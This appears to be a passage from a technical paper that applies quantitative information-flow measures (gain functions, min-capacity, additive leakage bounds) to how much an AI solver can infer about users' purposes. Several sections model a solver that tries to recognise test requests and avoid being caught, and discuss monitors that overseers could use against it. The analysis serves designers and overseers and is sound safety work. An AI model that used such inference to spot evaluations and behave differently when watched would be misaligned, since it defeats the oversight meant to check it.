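Several recent experiments have measured how much hiding information worsens a model's answers. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least personal information that each of nine models needed to give an equally good answer. On real chatbot requests, they could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details for GPT-5 and make another 8.6% vaguer. For the tiny model Qwen2.5-0.5B, they could delete only 19.3%. This is encouraging because it suggests that more capable solvers may need less information about their users. But the details were things like names and places, which matter less to most answers than the user's purpose does. The models were also poor at predicting which details they needed, and tended to keep too much.

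Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* that a detail's value depends on what the user is trying to do. They deleted one personal detail at a time from 384 requests and had a separate model score the answers. When the user wanted a task carried out, deleting a detail about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points on average, while deleting one about health raised it by 0.19. The gain may mean that irrelevant details distract the model, but it is small enough to be noise, since the requests were spread over 42 combinations of task and detail. For the same kind of task, replacing a health detail with an invented one scored about 14 points lower than deleting it, so disguising a purpose may reduce help more than hiding it does.

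If a detail's value depends on the purpose of the request, the filter has to know that purpose. Liu and colleagues therefore use a small model on the user's own computer to edit the request before the larger model sees it. Applied to a solver, this approach moves the human model into a weaker system that people can check more easily, but doesn't remove it.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the trade-off in this section. The team studied research agents that answer chains of questions using both a company's private documents and the web. An observer who sees only the web searches, as a search provider would, tries to guess what the agent is researching. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, first for success alone and then for success with a penalty for searches that revealed private facts.

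| Agent | Chains fully solved | Research questions guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% | 51.1% |
| Trained for success | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Trained for success and privacy | 58.1% | 24.2% |
| The same, with all named entities removed from searches | 52.6% | 4.7% |

Training for success alone made the agent leak more, which fits Shah's expectation that usefulness and information go together. But the privacy penalty removed well over half of that leakage while lowering success by only about one point. The agent still searched the web more often than the untrained one did, but it named the company in 17% of its searches instead of 43%. Much of what it had been revealing was therefore useless for the task, like the second bit in the running example. Removing every name, date and figure that a filter could find reduced the leakage much further, but lowered success by another 5.5 points.

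The low figures depend on a fairly weak observer, StepFun-3.5-Flash. On a sample of 100 chains, Claude Opus 4.7 both made and judged the guesses. It counted the research question as guessed 75.7% of the time even after privacy training, compared with 19.0% for StepFun on the same searches. Some of this gap probably reflects more generous judging, since Opus also gave guesses higher marks in a separate comparison. Opus recovered at least part of a private fact much less often, in 14.3% of cases, down from 52.0% before training. The training penalty targeted facts rather than purposes, so penalizing correct guesses of the purpose might hide it better. However, an agent can hardly search for something without hinting at what it wants to know.

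## What can be said when nobody knows the right gain function?

A designer rarely knows what a solver might do with knowledge of its users' purposes. The ranking of interfaces A and B has already reversed several times as the assumed aim changed, so a calculation for a single gain function could easily favour the wrong interface. Some results hold for large classes of gain functions, but it helps to know first how many kinds of measure there are to consider.

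### How wide the choice is

A vulnerability measure assigns a number to each set of beliefs the solver might hold. The right measure for some solver might conceivably not be a g-vulnerability at all. Alvim and colleagues proved in 2019 that this can't happen if the measure is never negative and has two other properties. It must be continuous, so that a tiny change in belief never makes it jump, and it must be convex. Convexity means that for any two sets of beliefs $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, and any $a$ between 0 and 1,

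$$V(a\pi^1 + (1-a)\pi^2) \ \le\ a\,V(\pi^1) + (1-a)\,V(\pi^2).$$

Every measure of this kind equals $V_g$ for some gain function $g$. This is the completeness theorem.

Convexity expresses the idea that more information never hurts the observer. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offices sends the next request, and one office mostly wants batteries while the other mostly wants armour. The right side is the average vulnerability when the solver knows which office won the toss. The left side is the vulnerability when it doesn't know and must work with a blend of the two offices' habits. If the left side were larger, learning the office's name would make the solver worse off on average, even though it could ignore the name. Alvim and colleagues show that, when we average over requests, convexity is equivalent to leakage never being negative, and also to the rule that post-processing a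 request never helps the observer.

The proof of completeness is easiest to see when the only question is whether a request is a test. Let $p$ be the probability that it is. Each action gains one amount if the request is a test and another if it isn't, so its expected gain plotted against $p$ is a straight line. The g-vulnerability at each $p$ is the height of the highest line there, so its graph never bends downwards.

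The proof starts with any convex curve and constructs actions that produce it. We choose a point on the curve and draw a line that touches the curve there and lies on or below it everywhere else. The line's heights at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ become the gains of a new action. Repeating this at every fraction between 0 and 1 gives a list of actions whose highest line matches the curve at all those points and, by continuity, at the points in between. With more than two purposes, flat surfaces replace the lines.

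For example, the quadratic vulnerability for this question is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Its tangent line at $p = 0.9$ has a height of 0.98 at $p = 1$ and −0.62 at $p = 0$. An observer who reports a 90% chance of a test gets these same quadratic scores when there is a test and when there isn't, respectively. The second gain is negative although the curve never is, and the theorem depends on allowing negative gains.

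The theorem does not cover a measure that records only whether the solver has reached some level of confidence. Suppose the measure is 1 when the best guess has a probability of at least 2/3, and 0 otherwise. A solver that is 70% sure of a battery starts at 1. If a request then leaves it either 90% sure or evenly divided, equally often, the average falls to 1/2, even though the solver has more evidence. The theorem still covers solvers that act only when they are at least two-thirds sure. A gain function with a "no guess" row worth 2/3 describes them well, because it measures how much they can expect to gain.

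Min-entropy, a familiar measure, can also break the rule if we average it over outputs. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, one secret has a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3. The output reveals the likelier secret a third of the time and otherwise leaves the two equally likely. Min-entropy is 0.58 bits before the output and averages 0.67 bits after it, so the observer would seem to have lost information. Min-entropy leakage avoids this problem by averaging the chances of a correct guess before taking the logarithm.

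Most reasonable measures are therefore g-vulnerabilities, so the designer has many gain functions to choose from. The choice doesn't matter when one interface is a post-processed version of the other, because post-processing never makes an interface less safe for any aim or prior. Alvim and colleagues note in their 2014 paper that the converse also holds, so an interface that is at least as safe as another for every aim and prior must be equivalent to a post-processed version of it. Neither A nor B is a post-processed version of the other, because a blank from A hides the field and a label from B never reveals the exact purpose, so we can't settle the choice between them without considering the solver's aim.

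### A limit on the ratio

We can still limit how much any solver benefits. Min-capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage under any prior, is easy to read from a channel table: take the largest entry in each column, add them up, and take the logarithm. Write the sum as

$$M = \sum_y \max_x C_{x,y}.$$

If no gain is negative, the ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability is never more than $M$, which is two to the power of the min-capacity. The proof takes two lines:

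$$V_g[\pi \triangleright C] = \sum_y \max_w \sum_x C_{x,y}\,\pi_x\, g(w,x) \ \le\ \sum_y \max_w \sum_x \left(\max_{x'} C_{x',y}\right) \pi_x\, g(w,x)$$

$$= \sum_y \left(\max_{x'} C_{x',y}\right) \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x) = M\, V_g(\pi).$$

The inequality replaces each entry of the table with the largest entry in its column. That largest entry doesn't depend on the secret, so we can move it outside the sum, which leaves the prior vulnerability. Alvim and colleagues call this result the Miracle Theorem because one number limits the leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function.

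For interface A, the four labels contribute 1/3 each and the blank contributes 2/3, so $M = 2$. For interface B, the two labels contribute 1 each, so $M = 2$ as well. Both have a min-capacity of 1 bit, and if no gain is negative, neither can more than double a solver's expected gain. This bound is useful before anyone has thought about the solver's aims, but it gives no reason to prefer either interface.

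Looking at individual requests does separate them. By the same argument, seeing a particular request $y$ multiplies the best expected gain by at most

$$\max_x \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\pi_x}.$$

*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) studies the logarithm of this number. With four equally likely purposes, the number is 4 for any label from interface A and 1 for a blank from A, while it is 2 for either label from interface B. Both interfaces average 2, but a monitor who worries about single requests should worry more about A.

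These per-request limits depend on the prior. If one request in a million is for armour, the label "armour" from interface A can multiply by a million the expected gain of a solver that gains only from armour. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) gives the limit that holds for every prior, which is the largest ratio between two entries in the same column. Both interfaces have columns that contain a zero, so neither has a finite limit of this kind.

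### Rare secrets and the worst case

The limit $M$ holds for every prior, so one might hope to lower it when the prior is known. Alvim and colleagues show that this is impossible unless we also know something about the aim. For any prior that gives every secret some probability, they construct a gain function that reaches the limit exactly. It pays only for naming the exact secret, and it pays more for rarer ones:

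$$g_\pi(w,x) = \begin{cases} m/\pi_x & \text{if } w = x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the probability of the rarest secret. Before the request, every guess has the same expected gain, since $\pi_x \times m/\pi_x = m$. Afterwards, the prior cancels in the same way and the best expected gain is $m$ times the sum of the column maximums. The ratio is therefore $M$.

Their example is the cancer test described earlier, where min-entropy leakage was zero but giving the rarer answer extra weight raised leakage to 0.87 bits. The largest entries in the test's two columns are 0.90, for a positive result in someone who is ill, and 0.93, for a negative result in someone who is well. They add up to 1.83, and log 1.83 is 0.87 bits, so no non-negative gain function can give a higher leakage.

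The same calculation applies to a solver that tries to recognize tests. The two hypothetical detectors in the section on guessing had the same AUROC, 0.90, but leaked different amounts when tests were rare. Their column maximums are 0.9 and 0.9 for the sensitive detector and 0.8 and 1 for the precise one, so both sums are 1.8. For any detector that does better than chance and either raises an alarm or doesn't, this sum is twice the AUROC. AUROC therefore determines the largest possible ratio for such a detector, though not what a particular solver gains from it.

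An inverse-prior solver is plausible, because a solver that wants to avoid being caught comes close to being one. It cares a lot about the rare requests that are tests and little about each of the others.

### What penalties change

The proof of the limit fails if any gain is negative. Replacing a table entry with a larger one increases a term with a positive gain but decreases a term with a negative gain, so the inequality can reverse.

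The slanted answers from the section on steering are an example. They gain 1 if they fit the user's purpose and lose $c$ if they don't. With $c = 3$, interface A raises the expected gain from 0 to 1/3, which is not a finite multiple of 0. The limit already fails at $c = 0.2$, where the expected gain rises from 0.10 to 0.40, a factor of four.

We can restore the limit by adding $c$ to every gain so that none is negative. With $c = 3$, the expected gain under interface A rises from 3 to 3⅓. The limit allows it to reach 6, which is 3 on the original scale. But no answer gains more than 1 on that scale, so the limit doesn't rule anything out.

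Small penalties do less harm. On the original scale, the restored limit is $2V_g(\pi) + c$. At $c = 0.2$ this is 2 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.40, which is what the solver achieves under either interface. The limit remains exact up to $c = 1/3$. Above $1/3$ it equals $c$, and it is useless once $c$ reaches 1.

To see what rescaling and shifting do in general, multiply every gain by a positive number $k$, and add an amount $b_x$ to every gain when the secret is $x$. The added amounts are the same whichever action the solver chooses, so they don't affect its choice. They also have the same average before and after the request, because the posteriors average back to the prior. Writing $g'$ for the new gain function,

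$$V_{g'}(\pi) = k\,V_g(\pi) + \sum_x \pi_x b_x, \qquad V_{g'}[\pi \triangleright C] = k\,V_g[\pi \triangleright C] + \sum_x \pi_x b_x.$$

Subtracting removes the shift but leaves the factor $k$, and dividing removes $k$ only if there is no shift.

This explains why a limit on the ratio can cover gains of any size but is hard to apply to penalties. A limit on the difference should allow penalties, since shifting the gains removes them, but require some restriction on the size of the gains, because doubling the gains doubles the leakage.

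### A limit on the difference

A suitable restriction is on the spread of each action's gains, meaning the difference between what the action earns under the most and the least favourable secret. Let the spread be at most $s$ for every action. If a request changes the solver's beliefs from $\pi$ to $p(\cdot \mid y)$, the expected gain of any one action can then rise by at most $s$ times the amount of probability that has moved from some purposes to others. The best action can't improve by more than this either. Averaging over requests gives

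$$\mathcal{L}^{+}_g(\pi, C) \ \le\ s \sum_y p(y) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x \left| p(x \mid y) - \pi_x \right|.$$

Alvim and colleagues prove that some gain function reaches this limit for every channel and prior. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of entries in the table, so it is practical even for large ones. (An unknown prior makes matters harder. Even for a solver that must name the exact secret, deciding whether some prior pushes the additive leakage above a given level is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large table.)

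Unlike the min-capacity limit, this limit is different for interfaces A and B. A label from interface A appears a third of the time and moves 3/4 of the probability onto one purpose, while a blank moves none. Either label from interface B moves half of the probability.

| Limit, with four equally likely purposes | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, averaged over requests (no negative gains) | 2 | 2 |
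| Ratio for a single request (no negative gains) | 4 | 2 |
| Difference, when no action's gains spread over more than 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The limit in the last row also applies to slanted answers, whose gains span a range of width $1 + c$. At $c = 0.2$, the additive leakage can't exceed 0.30 under interface A or 0.60 under interface B, and the actual leakage is 0.30 under both. At $c = 3$, the limits are 1 and 2, and the actual leakage is 1/3 and 0, respectively. Large penalties therefore also loosen this limit, but it always holds.

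For rare secrets, the limit on the ratio can look large while the limit on the difference looks small. The cancer test can multiply an expected gain by as much as 1.83, but with a spread of 1 it can add at most about 0.013, because so few people are ill. If a missed cancer mattered a thousand times as much, the spread would be 1,000 and the limit on the difference about 13. An overseer who relies on that limit therefore has to estimate how much is at stake in the worst case.

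### When the secret is uncertain too

A solver might try to learn something other than a request's purpose, such as which company sent it or whether that company is about to launch a product. Alvim and colleagues consider this possibility using an example from Cynthia Dwork. Someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. Similarly, a solver that knows which companies make armour learns something about the sender from the label "armour".

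As long as the request depends on the other fact only through the purpose, the request can't multiply the expected gain from knowing that fact by more than the limit $M$, however strong the correlation is. So a designer doesn't need to foresee every correlation the solver might discover.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018), a paper in information theory, considers an observer who wants to guess some function of the secret, possibly a randomized one, when the designer doesn't know which function. The largest factor by which the observer's chance of success can increase is again $M$. This maximum doesn't grow if some correct guesses are worth more than others, as they are for someone watching network traffic mainly for contact between particular suspects.

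*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) extends this approach with a different kind of gain function. The observer may randomize its guess, and its gain depends only on the probability $t$ that it names the truth, so $g(t)$ is a curve rather than a table of actions and secrets. For example, a curve that rises and then levels off suits an observer who needs only a moderate chance of being right. *Maximal g-leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observer's expected gain from guessing any such function of the secret can increase.

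Kurri and colleagues prove that maximal g-leakage is at most the min-capacity if gains are never negative. The two are equal if the curve starts at zero with a finite upward slope and never bends upwards. Maximal g-leakage is therefore 1 bit for both running interfaces with every curve of this type.

All these limits assume that the observer's beliefs are correct and that it judges an uncertain gain by its average, which a cautious solver might not do. *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) represents the observer's aversion to risk with a single parameter. The observer assigns a probability to every secret, and its gain is the probability it assigned to the true one. The leakage is min-entropy leakage when the observer is indifferent to risk, and Shannon leakage at a particular degree of caution.

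Caution can raise the limit on the ratio. Suppose a solver values an uncertain gain by averaging the square roots of the possible gains and squaring the result. A 1/4 chance of gaining 1 is then worth 1/16 to it, and a 1/2 chance is worth 1/4, so either interface multiplies the value by 4 instead of 2. Zarrabian and Sadeghi prove the general limits for averages of this type, but they leave open whether any averaging rule that exceeds the usual limit describes a meaningful observer. Ordinary risk aversion looks like a good candidate, but the simplest way to model it is to enter the square roots in the table as the gains and average them normally. The solver then makes the same choices, and the usual limit applies.

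### Reporting a range

A designer can combine these limits with a list of plausible aims. The list should at least include naming the exact purpose, recognizing a test, using only part of the purpose, declining to guess, and steering with a penalty for mistakes. The designer can then compute the additive leakage for each aim under each interface and report the range instead of a single figure.

For the guessing aims in the earlier comparison of interfaces, the additive leakage ranges from 1/12 to 1/4 under interface A and from 0 to 1/2 under interface B. No action in those tables has gains that differ by more than 1, so the limits of 1/4 and 1/2 apply. The listed aims already reach both limits, so adding another aim that meets the same condition could not raise either maximum.

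If the largest figure had been well below the limit, the designer should have looked for a missing aim. The proof of the limit helps with this because it constructs a gain function that reaches the limit. For the cancer test, Alvim and colleagues interpret that function's table as a choice between treating and not treating a patient. A designer can likewise ask whether the worst-case table describes anything the solver could do. If it doesn't, the gap between the largest figure and the limit may be harmless.

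The next step is to change one assumption at a time and see which one changes the result most. For the guessing aims, the result depends most on whether the solver can use partial knowledge. Interface B leaks 1/2 to a solver that needs only the field, and nothing to one that needs to be more than half sure of the exact purpose. For steering, the result depends most on the penalty and on whether the solver can slant its answers to a whole field. The prior should be varied too, because interface B hides tests from a solver with a single guess only if tests are no more common than real armour requests.

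A designer who can't rule out any of the guessing aims and wants the smallest worst case should choose interface A, whose additive leakage never exceeds 1/4. Interface B is better for a designer who is confident that the solver can't benefit from knowing the field.

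## When does the gain-function model misdescribe a solver?

The advice to choose interface A when any guessing aim is possible depends on averaging over requests. It also assumes that the solver's beliefs are correct, that each user has one fixed purpose, and that users don't hide it. If any of these assumptions fails, the advice may be wrong.

### Averages and certainty

For a solver that must name the exact purpose, interfaces A and B tie on average but not in the worst case, because only A ever makes the solver certain. Alvim and colleagues define the worst case as the highest vulnerability that any single request produces:

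$$V_g^{\max}[\pi \triangleright C] = \max_y V_g(p(\cdot \mid y)).$$

| The solver's aim | Average, A | Average, B | Worst case, A | Worst case, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the exact purpose | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Say whether it is a test | 5/6 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Name the field | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Name the purpose or decline for 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Slant the answer, $c = 3$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

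If safety is measured by the worst case, interface B is at least as safe as A for any gain function. Because vulnerability is convex, it is highest when the solver is certain of some purpose. Interface A can make the solver certain of any one of the purposes, so its worst case is as bad as possible. Contrary to the earlier advice, a designer should therefore prefer B if a single request that the solver fully understands could cause a disaster.

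The two interfaces tie on recognizing tests because the label "energy" rules one out for certain.

A worst-case measure ignores how often the worst case happens. An interface that exposes one request in a million scores the same as one that exposes them all. If a single exposed request is enough to cause harm, the number of requests matters too. Under interface A, the chance that at least one of ten requests reveals its purpose is $1 - (2/3)^{10}$, or about 98%. If each request instead had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing its purpose, the chance would be about one in 100,000. Huang and colleagues used a similar measure on AI assistants, counting a leak if any of five replies revealed the user's secret.

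### Solvers that act above a threshold

A gain function with a "no guess" row describes the benefit to a solver that acts only when it is confident enough. But overseers may care more about how often the solver acts, which can change abruptly even when the benefit barely changes.

Suppose requests arrive through interface B, and the solver tailors its answer whenever one purpose has a probability above 51%. When the four purposes are equally likely, each label leaves two purposes at 50%, so the solver never tailors its answer. If tests then rise from 25% to 26% of requests and real armour requests fall to 24%, a request labelled "armour" has a 26/50, or 52%, chance of being a test. The solver now tailors its answer to every request with that label, which is half of all requests. If the standard answer is worth 0.51, the solver's expected gain rises only from 0.51 to 0.515.

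The share of requests on which the solver acts is therefore not a g-vulnerability. It violates continuity here, and it violated convexity in the previous section, where evidence made a fairly confident solver act less often.

Thresholds are less of a problem for the worst case. Alvim and colleagues show that it requires only quasi-convexity, meaning that a blend of two beliefs is never worth more than the better of the two. A measure that is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it is quasi-convex, because a blend can assign a purpose 60% probability only if one of the blended beliefs assigns it at least 60%. An overseer can therefore use the worst case to determine correctly whether the solver will ever act, and extra evidence never changes a yes to a no, but the overseer still has to count separately how often the solver acts.

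A threshold can also be a safeguard. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describe a monitor for questions about personal data, such as someone's age. The monitor rejects a question if the answer would lead the asker to give the true value a probability above 0.15.

A refusal can itself reveal something. Suppose an office leaves the word "test" on a third of its tests and sends all its other requests unlabelled. If a monitor withholds the labelled requests, a solver can infer from a gap in the numbering that the missing request was a test. The proposed solution is to refuse whenever any possible secret would break the limit, so that a refusal doesn't depend on the actual secret. For this office, the monitor would have to withhold every request until somebody fixed the labels. The examples in the slides concern personal data, but the same problem would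 arise for anyone who filters requests to a solver.

### Mistaken beliefs

The standard model assumes that the observer knows the prior and the channel and updates by Bayes' rule. A solver that gets any of these wrong does no better on average than one that gets them right, so posterior vulnerability is still an upper bound on its average success.

A solver with mistaken beliefs can gain more from seeing requests than the leakage calculated for a well-informed solver. Suppose 7/8 of requests are for batteries, but the solver wrongly believes that armour, with a true share of 1/16, is the most common purpose. Before seeing a request, it guesses correctly 1/16 of the time, while a well-informed solver guesses correctly 7/8 of the time. An interface that reveals every purpose lets both guess correctly every time. The additive leakage is therefore 1/8 for the well-informed solver and 15/16 for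 the mistaken one, because the requests also correct its mistake.

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, argue that a fall in uncertainty is an inadequate measure of leakage when an attacker's assumptions might be wrong. They measure the accuracy of its beliefs instead. If the solver gives the true purpose a probability of $b$ before the request and $b'$ afterwards, the leakage is

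$$\log_2 \frac{b'}{b}.$$

Suppose the solver considers four purposes equally likely, and a misleading detail in a test makes it 97% sure that the purpose is a battery, with 1% on each of the others. Its Shannon entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24, so it seems to have learned a great deal, even though the probability it gives to the true purpose has fallen from 25% to 1%. Leakage measured by that probability is −4.6 bits.

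Fairoze and colleagues nearly applied this measure to language models, because they had chosen the secret numbers and could check the decoder's probabilities against them. A monitor usually can't make the same check because it doesn't know the user's real purpose.

### Judging a single request

Soares and colleagues keep the separation between belief and truth but don't require the monitor to know the truth. The baseline can be the best-informed beliefs available, and the gain function can be any that suits the observer. If $w_q$ is the best action for a solver with beliefs $q$, its vulnerability against the baseline $p$ is

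$$V_g(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p_x\, g(w_q, x),$$

averaged over the best actions if several tie. For a single request, the baseline is usually the posterior. The leakage is then what the solver can expect from its new best action minus what it could expect from its old one, with both judged by the posterior. It is never negative.

The first section applied this idea to a solver with one guess, when 7/8 of requests were for batteries, 1/16 were for armour and 1/16 were tests. Soares and colleagues work through the same example with Shannon entropy, which is 0.67 bits before the request. The label "armour" rules out batteries and leaves even odds between armour and a test, so the entropy rises to 1 bit. Simply subtracting the new entropy from the old gives a leakage of −0.33 bits.

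We repair this by scoring the old beliefs against the new ones. The solver had given probability 1/16 to each purpose that is still possible, so its old beliefs have an expected loss of $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{16} = 4$ bits under the logarithmic score. Its new beliefs have an expected loss of 1 bit, so the leakage is 3 bits.

| Label | How often | Simple subtraction | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Energy" | 7/8 | 0.67 bits | 0.19 bits |
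| "Armour" | 1/8 | −0.33 bits | 3 bits |
| Average | | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |

The averages agree, but a monitor that used simple subtraction would treat the most revealing label as harmless.

The other example is a filter. A company lets people ask whether its health database contains a case of some disease, and a program gives the true answer two times in three. Both answers are equally likely beforehand. An attacker who sees "yes" has a 2/3 chance of being right by guessing "yes", which is the best guess. The company thinks this chance is too high and adds a second step, which always passes on "no" but changes "yes" to "no" half the time.

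Suppose the second step now turns that "yes" into "no". If the truth is "no", the attacker would see "no" with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If the truth is "yes", the probability is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The attacker should therefore guess "no", and is right with probability

$$\frac{5/6}{5/6 + 2/3} = \frac{5}{9}.$$

If the true answer was "no", the attacker guesses correctly with the filter but would have guessed wrongly without it, even though the risk seems to have fallen from 2/3 to 5/9.

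The figures 2/3 and 5/9 aren't comparable, because 2/3 applies only when the first step gave "yes", while 5/9 also covers cases where it gave "no". To judge the filter, we have to count all the cases. It turns a wrong guess into a right one in 1 case out of 12 and a right guess into a wrong one in 2 out of 12, so the attacker's overall chance of guessing right falls from 2/3 to 7/12. The filter is worth having, but someone who knows the true answer can find cases in which it helped the attacker.

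The naive calculation can also make a safeguard look harmful. Soares and colleagues apply their measure to a published dataset of people's locations, not to an AI system. In their example, an attacker who saw only a noisy version of the data was led to a dataset that the real records ruled out. The naive calculation still gave this attacker a 6/7 chance of reconstructing the original, compared with 2/3 for an attacker who saw the data without noise.

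### How closely do language models follow Bayes' rule?

Soares and colleagues still assume that the observer updates correctly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using language models with up to 14 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. For example, they measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's probability that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They compared this with the change Bayes' rule requires, given the probability the model assigned to the sentence for an admirer of each author.

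The correlation between the actual and required changes rose with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But every model changed its probabilities too little. Even in the Qwen model, the changes in log odds were only about half as large as required. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the evidence sentences they used were very improbable as text.

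Whether a solver loses anything by updating too little on evidence depends on the gain function. Suppose a user has one of two equally likely purposes, and a clue is four times as probable under one as under the other. The correct posterior for the favored purpose is 80%, but a solver that moves half as far in log odds reaches only 67%. If the solver gets one guess at the purpose, it loses nothing, because it would make the same guess at either probability. But if it slants its answers toward a purpose only when that purpose's probability is above 75%, it will fail to slant them when the correct posterior says it should.

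Newer models do much better when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented world with eight protein classes, told them all the relevant probabilities, and had them choose experiments to identify a hidden class. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal observer did. When the models could reason first, their probabilities were almost exact, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal observer throughout.

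In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported invented results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal observer. Since that model dates from 2025, it seems safest to assume that a current solver with similar tools makes few mistakes applying Bayes' rule.

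The protein experiment supplied the right probabilities (the prior and the channel), but a solver receiving real requests would have to learn them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to this. A model recommends one of three flights to a user, sees which one the user prefers, and repeats this for five rounds. To do well, it has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

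Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant barely more often than chance. Training it on users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training it on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. The activations of the model trained on true choices also contained more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. A developer could therefore make a solver much better at inferring goals by changing only the answers it is trained on.

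The gain-function model also assumes that the solver has a single set of beliefs. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and checked whether a bettor could exploit the answers for a guaranteed profit. A bettor could do so more than half the time for almost every model and type of error when each question came in a separate conversation. With all the questions in one conversation, the bettor could do so in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A solver that handles each request separately may therefore act on contradictory beliefs, even if each conversation makes sense on its own.

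Asking the solver for its probabilities may not reveal what it believes, either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes beliefs that obey the laws of probability from beliefs that match what a model does, and a model can have one without the other. In practice, researchers can instead measure how well the solver performs with and without the information, as many experiments in earlier sections did. But those measurements will go out of date quickly. Imran and colleagues expect concealing things from models to become harder as they get better at drawing conclusions from subtle cues.

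### Goals that are vague or change

A gain function $g(w,x)$ requires a definite purpose $x$, but people often have several purposes or haven't decided on one. Choosing a richer secret fixes this fairly easily. In the flight experiment, the secret is a weight for each of four features, and a materials solver could likewise treat "undecided" as one more purpose. Vague goals are also harder to infer. When Tsvilodub and colleagues randomized some of the users' choices, agreement with the ideal assistant fell significantly with three random choices but not with one.

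Answers that change the user's goal are harder to model. Suppose a customer asks about solar cells, and the solver's answer persuades them to build batteries instead and recommends an excellent battery material. The answer is useless for the original purpose but ideal for the new one. We could list both purposes in the table, but we would still have to choose which one to use when measuring help, because the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

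When users' goals change, their later requests also change. In the running example, suppose the solver's answers gradually persuade every solar-cell customer to switch to batteries. Batteries then account for half of all requests, and armour and tests for a quarter each.

| Chance of naming the exact purpose | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No request seen | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Interface A | 1/2 | 2/3 |
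| Interface B | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The solver now guesses correctly more often under both interfaces, but additive leakage falls from 1/4 to 1/6 under interface A and stays at 1/4 under B. An overseer who tracked only leakage might think interface A had become safer, when the solver had made its users more predictable.

A better model would let the purpose change from one request to the next, with probabilities that depend on the solver's answers. Parts of such a model already exist. Soares and colleagues mention work by Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks on secrets that change over time, in which the observer is unsure what process generates them. *Where and What* (2026) describes an AI system that recommends items through conversation, using inverse planning with preferences that can change during the dialogue.

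An overseer who tracks a change also needs to know how much of it the solver caused, which requires comparing users who received different answers. The persuasion experiments make this comparison for attitudes and donations, and a similar experiment could record whether people still want the same material after talking to the solver.

### Users who disguise their requests

So far, users have been passive, but someone who knows that a solver may infer their purpose can try to hide it. For example, a customer who wants either a battery or armour could always send a request for each and throw away the answer they don't need. If they always send the real request first, or always send it second, a solver that knows this habit also knows the purpose. But if they flip a coin to decide the order, the order reveals nothing, and the solver guesses correctly only half the time.

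*Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) provides a theory of such contests. A defender and an attacker each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and each pair of actions determines a channel. The attacker wants posterior vulnerability to be high, and the defender wants it low.

One of their results is the same as for the customer's coin. A program combines a secret bit with a bit that the attacker supplies, and returns either the sum (without carrying) or its opposite. An attacker who knows which version the defender chose can work out the secret, whichever version it is and whichever bit the attacker supplies, so the payoff is 1 for every pair of fixed choices. In an ordinary game, choosing at random between actions that all give a payoff of 1 would also give 1, but here choosing the version by a hidden coin flip reduces the payoff to 1/2.

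The difference arises because the attacker doesn't know which channel produced the output and has to treat it as coming from a mixture. If the defender uses channel $C_d$ with probability $\delta_d$, convexity gives

$$V\Big[\pi \triangleright \sum_d \delta_d C_d\Big] \ \le\ \sum_d \delta_d\, V[\pi \triangleright C_d].$$

Alvim and colleagues prove that every such game still has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. They also give a method for computing the defender's strategy.

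The attacker may also have to randomize. In another of their examples, a server compares the defender's secret bit with a bit that the attacker submits, using one of two comparisons. Two of the four combinations of comparison and submitted bit reveal the secret, and the other two reveal nothing. Both sides do best to choose at random, and the attacker then guesses correctly 3/4 of the time. A solver that can choose which clarifying question to ask is in a similar position, so a user may not be able to predict its questions.

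The coin flip achieves nothing if the solver can tell which of the customer's two requests is the decoy. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) compares choices hidden from the attacker with choices the attacker can see. Language models can often tell tests from real requests, so they might also recognize a carelessly written decoy.

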